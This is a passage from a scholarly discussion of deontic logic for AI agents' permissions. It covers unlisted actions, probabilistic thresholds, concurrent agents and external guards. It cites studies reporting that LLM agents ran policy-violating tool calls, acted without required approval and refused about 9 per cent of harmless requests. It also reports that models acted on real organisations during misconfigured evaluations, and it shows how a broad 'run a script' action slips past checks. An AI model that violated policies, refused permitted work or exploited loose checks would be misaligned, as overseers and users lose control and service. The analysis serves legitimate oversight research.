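This repair creates a problem for DL+. A request to a computer system nearly always changes something, if only a log, a usage counter or the agent's own record of the reply. If the states recorded all of this, hardly any A(u) would be empty, and DL+ would almost always give the same verdicts as DL. Whether the agent's requests fall into the gap therefore depends on which traces the modeller ignores. A sensible policy is to record any trace on which a later effect depends. The states must then include the number of failed logins, because failed logins can lead to a locked account, even though none of the office's rules is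 about that number.

In the last chapter of his book, Czelakowski takes up the frame problem, the old difficulty of deciding what an action leaves unchanged. According to *A formal theory of action*, one solution is to assume that an action leaves a situation as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary. We must be able to withdraw conclusions that rest on this assumption. Ordinary logical consequence doesn't allow that, because adding premises never removes a conclusion, so the book introduces non-monotonic reasoning, which does.

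In the login example, the first log entry is evidence that failed logins have an effect. An agent that noticed it could withdraw its conclusion that they have none, with two attempts left before the account locks. If the system locked accounts after a single failure, the agent would get this evidence only when the account locked. The assumption can also fail for a whole test environment. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted on three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The designers of those evaluations had presumably ruled out effects beyond the test.

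### Actions that nobody listed

The file agent's program begins by finding A(u), which it cannot do for an action missing from the specification. For example, an update might give the storage software a "share" function, which makes a file public. Many lookup routines return an empty set for a name they do not contain. A program built on such a routine would find no results for "share the payroll list", so DL+ would put the request in the gap and DL would forbid it. This is the same as the login error, but it affects every action the modeller did not know about.

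An easy fix is to add an "unknown action" verdict, which the program treats as a refusal, but this doesn't help when a listed action is too general. If "run a script" is on the list, one script can edit the draft and another can delete the payroll list. The action then has both lawful and unlawful results in almost every state, so DL+ permits it, and the agent can do nearly anything by running a script.

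Checking the transition instead of the action deals with many of these cases. The program runs the script on a copy of the folder, compares the copy before and after, and looks up the change in R. Since R applies to transitions, it does not matter whether anyone had listed the script. (The modeller would have to drop the condition that only transitions by listed actions can be lawful.)

The comparison still covers only what the states record. The file agent's states do not record who else can open a file, so the comparison would show no change if the agent shared the payroll list. A trial run on a copy also misses effects outside the folder, such as an email that the script sends. New actions can therefore require new conditions in the states and new rules, which nobody can write before knowing what the actions do.

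### Actions that might work

In an elementary action system, A(u) either has a member or is empty, so an action that works once in a thousand attempts counts as possible. This suits the chess player's move in Czelakowski's example, because accidental disturbances hardly matter there, but they do matter when an archer shoots. In *Freedom and Enforcement in Action*, Czelakowski (2015) therefore adds the probability that an action leads from one state to another, given that the agent performs it. His simplest example is the probability that an arrow shot from given initial conditions hits the bull's-eye. A probabilistic action system is an elementary one with such probabilities added to its actions, and they reflect both the agent's abilities and external forces.

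A threshold can link these probabilities to the statuses of DL+. For an action in state u, let l be the total probability of its lawful results and m the total probability of its unlawful ones. For a threshold t greater than zero, one could say that the action is

- permitted if l ≥ t;
- forbidden if l < t and m ≥ t;
- neither if both l and m are below t.

If every possible result has some positive probability and t is small enough, these are the verdicts of DL+. Raising t widens the gap.

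Suppose a failing file server carries out only 3 per cent of the requests it receives. A lost request counts as having no result, because the agent has deleted nothing. When the clean-up tool's request gets through, the tool deletes the payroll list two times in three and the draft otherwise.

| Request | l | m | t = 0.01 | t = 0.02 | t = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete the payroll list | 0 | 0.03 | forbidden | forbidden | neither |
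| delete the draft | 0.03 | 0 | permitted | permitted | neither |
| run the clean-up tool | 0.01 | 0.02 | permitted | forbidden | neither |

At a threshold of 0.05, all three requests are too unlikely to succeed, so they fall into the gap. The clean-up tool takes on all three statuses in turn as the threshold rises, because the threshold excludes its lawful result before its unlawful one.

Adding up the probabilities before comparing them with t prevents a modeller from changing the verdict by splitting an unlawful state. If the program compared each probability separately with a threshold of 0.05, an unlawful state with probability 0.06 would make the action forbidden, but the action would no longer be forbidden if the modeller split that state into two with probability 0.03 each.

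Repetition is harder to deal with. When the threshold t is 0.05, a single request to delete the payroll list with a 3 per cent chance of success is in the gap. If requests succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of two succeeds is 1 − 0.97², or about 5.9 per cent, which is above the threshold. After forty requests the chance is about 70 per cent, but a program that checks each request separately still treats every one as too unlikely to count. The threshold should therefore apply to the whole plan, including retries.

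Independence is an assumption that may not hold. If the server has cut off either all deletions or none, with a 3 per cent chance that it has cut off none, then forty requests are no more likely to delete anything than one. Dix and colleagues make the same point in their tank example. If a vehicle is a T-80 with probability 0.4 and its turret is of a certain type with probability 0.3, the probability of both is 0.12 only if the two identifications are independent. A program that doesn't know how events depend on each other can assume the worst case, but it will then forbid some harmless plans.

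Dix and colleagues also allow probabilities that add up to less than one. In one of their examples, image software gives a vehicle a probability of 0.5 of being a T-72 and 0.4 of being a T-80, leaving 0.1 unassigned. The same approach suits the placeholder result for unchecked effects. Suppose the modeller can establish only that a request to delete the payroll list succeeds with probability 0.03 and is lost with probability 0.90. The remaining 0.07 goes to "something unknown". Then m is 0.10, so the request is again forbidden at a threshold of 0.05.

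A single threshold also treats a small chance of losing the payroll list the same as a small chance of losing the draft. A lower threshold for unlawful results is better. With thresholds of 0.05 for permission and 0.01 for prohibition, deleting the draft is neither permitted nor forbidden, while deleting the payroll list and running the clean-up tool are forbidden. Choosing the two numbers requires a judgement about how bad the unlawful results are, which the rules and probabilities don't provide.

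### When others act at the same time

An action system describes what happens when one agent takes a step and nothing else changes. Suppose an archive holds two copies of a contract, and the rules require at least one to survive. Two agents have orders to free up space. Each checks the archive while both copies exist and correctly finds that deleting one is lawful. They then delete different copies, and the contract is lost.

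Shi's models avoid this error by assigning next states to combinations of actions, one for each agent. Deleting the first copy then has a lawful result if the other agent waits and an unlawful result if the other agent deletes the second copy, so it is a mixed action. Under the clause for P in DL+, each agent may still delete its copy. If permission requires the agent to ensure a lawful result, neither may, and the archive stays full.

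A duty to act can leave an agent with no safe choice. In Shi's example of the two factories, the large one can ensure that the fish survive only by dumping at most 40 grams of pollutant a day. A contract that obliges it to dump at least 30 grams leaves it some safe amounts, but one that requires at least 50 leaves none. Similarly, if each archive agent had to delete one copy, neither could guarantee on its own that the archived contract survived. They would have to coordinate, for example by agreeing to delete the same copy.

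Combinations of actions quickly make a model large. With eleven actions each, two agents have 121 combinations in every state and three have 1,331. Shi proves that the time needed to check a formula grows only in proportion to the length of the formula and the size of the model, but the size of the model includes all these combinations. Czelakowski notes in his paper on compound actions that a full description of a situation can include agents and how they cooperate, but he works with a simplified description that leaves them out.

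A lock usually takes less work. If nobody else can change the archive between an agent's check and its action, the one-agent model is accurate for that moment, and the second agent then finds only one copy left. Locks also help with requests in the gap. Without a lock, the file agent could ask to delete the missing notes and get the verdict "no possible effect" before a colleague saves new notes under the same name. If the program lets requests in the gap through, the agent deletes her work. DL would have refused the request, though again for a poor reason.

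Some frameworks, such as that of Dix and colleagues, rule out such interference by assuming that an agent can directly change another agent's state only by sending it messages. That is plausible for a program with private data, but an office folder is shared, and the office cannot lock systems that belong to somebody else.

### Knowing the rule and following it

A designer who relies on DL+'s verdicts to keep an agent within the rules assumes that the agent will obey, although the truth conditions of DL+ do not. The agent has to reach the right verdict and also act on it. Better information can correct an agent that wrongly infers that an action is permitted, but it cannot correct one that knows the action is forbidden and does it anyway.

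Sometimes an agent built on a language model cannot infer an action's status. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies this situation using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano. Their tools return ordinary business data without the facts that determine compliance. If the rules ban sending confidential files outside the company and nothing the agent sees marks a file as confidential, even a perfectly obedient agent may send it. The benchmark therefore also evaluates a separate checker, Sentinel, which has access to the hidden facts.

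*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tests tool calls whose compliance depends on details such as the amount of a transfer, the owner of a record or the state in which the call runs. Even with the policy in its instructions, a frontier agent let violating calls run in 13 to 15 per cent of the episodes designed to contain a threat. It also rejected about 9 per cent of harmless requests. The violations alone could come from disregarding the policy or from failing to infer what it requires. The rejections suggest that at least part of the problem is inference, because an agent that simply disregarded the policy would have no reason to refuse what the policy allows.

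Agents have further difficulties with longer policies. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) gives each task its own long policy document, so that a model cannot learn one set of rules from repeated exposure. It tests thirty model configurations from eleven providers against 824 criteria, which programs check by inspecting the final state of the workspace and the outside services. Forgiving a single missed criterion roughly doubles the scores of the leading configurations, so they evidently do most of a job correctly but miss one requirement. Inspecting the final state cannot show whether the agent overlooked, misunderstood or ignored that requirement.

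*DelegationBench* (2026) comes closer to isolating obedience. In one of its studies, a model receives a standing policy and a task, and can act or ask for approval. If it asks, it gets an approval, a denial or an approval with a change, and a program then checks its tool calls against the policy. The tasks come from twelve templates for files, calendars, communication and configuration. The study tested five model families: GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini, GPT-OSS and Qwen.

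The models acted without a required approval in 2 of 600 cases, or 0.33 per cent. In 268 valid episodes with a denial, no model took the denied action. A denial leaves the model almost nothing to infer, so this is good evidence that the models seldom defy a clear prohibition in simple tasks. It doesn't show that they never do, because the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.41 per cent for the five families together and 6.64 per cent for a single family with about 54 episodes. The checks were also incomplete. In three of the communication templates, the model could not see the message text that its actions required, and the program did not verify what the messages contained.

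A smaller control with five templates varied whether the model had permission and whether it had a fact it needed. When the model had to ask, accuracy was 10.8 to 24.8 percentage points lower if permission was missing and 12.0 to 28.8 points lower if information was missing, depending on the scoring rule. A missing fact seems to lower accuracy about as much as a missing permission, which matters for DL+ because its verdicts depend on both the state and the norms.

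Subtracting one study's rate from the other's does not show that nearly all violations are errors of inference, because the tasks differ too much. *AgentPolicyForge* builds its threat episodes to elicit violations, whereas *DelegationBench* states a simple policy and lets the model ask. Still, the results fit the view that current models are better at following a status they have been told than at working one out.

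If that is right, computing verdicts outside the model addresses the larger problem, provided the list of effects is accurate. AgenticRei also blocks the call when the verdict is negative, so for calls that pass through the check, it no longer matters whether the model would obey. Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich similarly describe enforcement in markets on digital infrastructure as happening mainly in advance, because the infrastructure lets through only the transactions it has authorised. Elsewhere, a prohibited act can still take effect, and the prohibition only marks that effect as undesirable.

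Enforcing a prohibition in advance can remove it from DL+. If a guard blocks every request to delete the payroll list, the deletion has no possible result, so DL+ no longer forbids it, although DL still does. A modeller who worked out the effects by observing the guarded system would find no deletion to prohibit. An engineer reading the resulting specification might then remove the guard as unnecessary, which would let the agent delete the list. To prevent this, the modeller has to work out A(u) for the system as it would behave without the guard.
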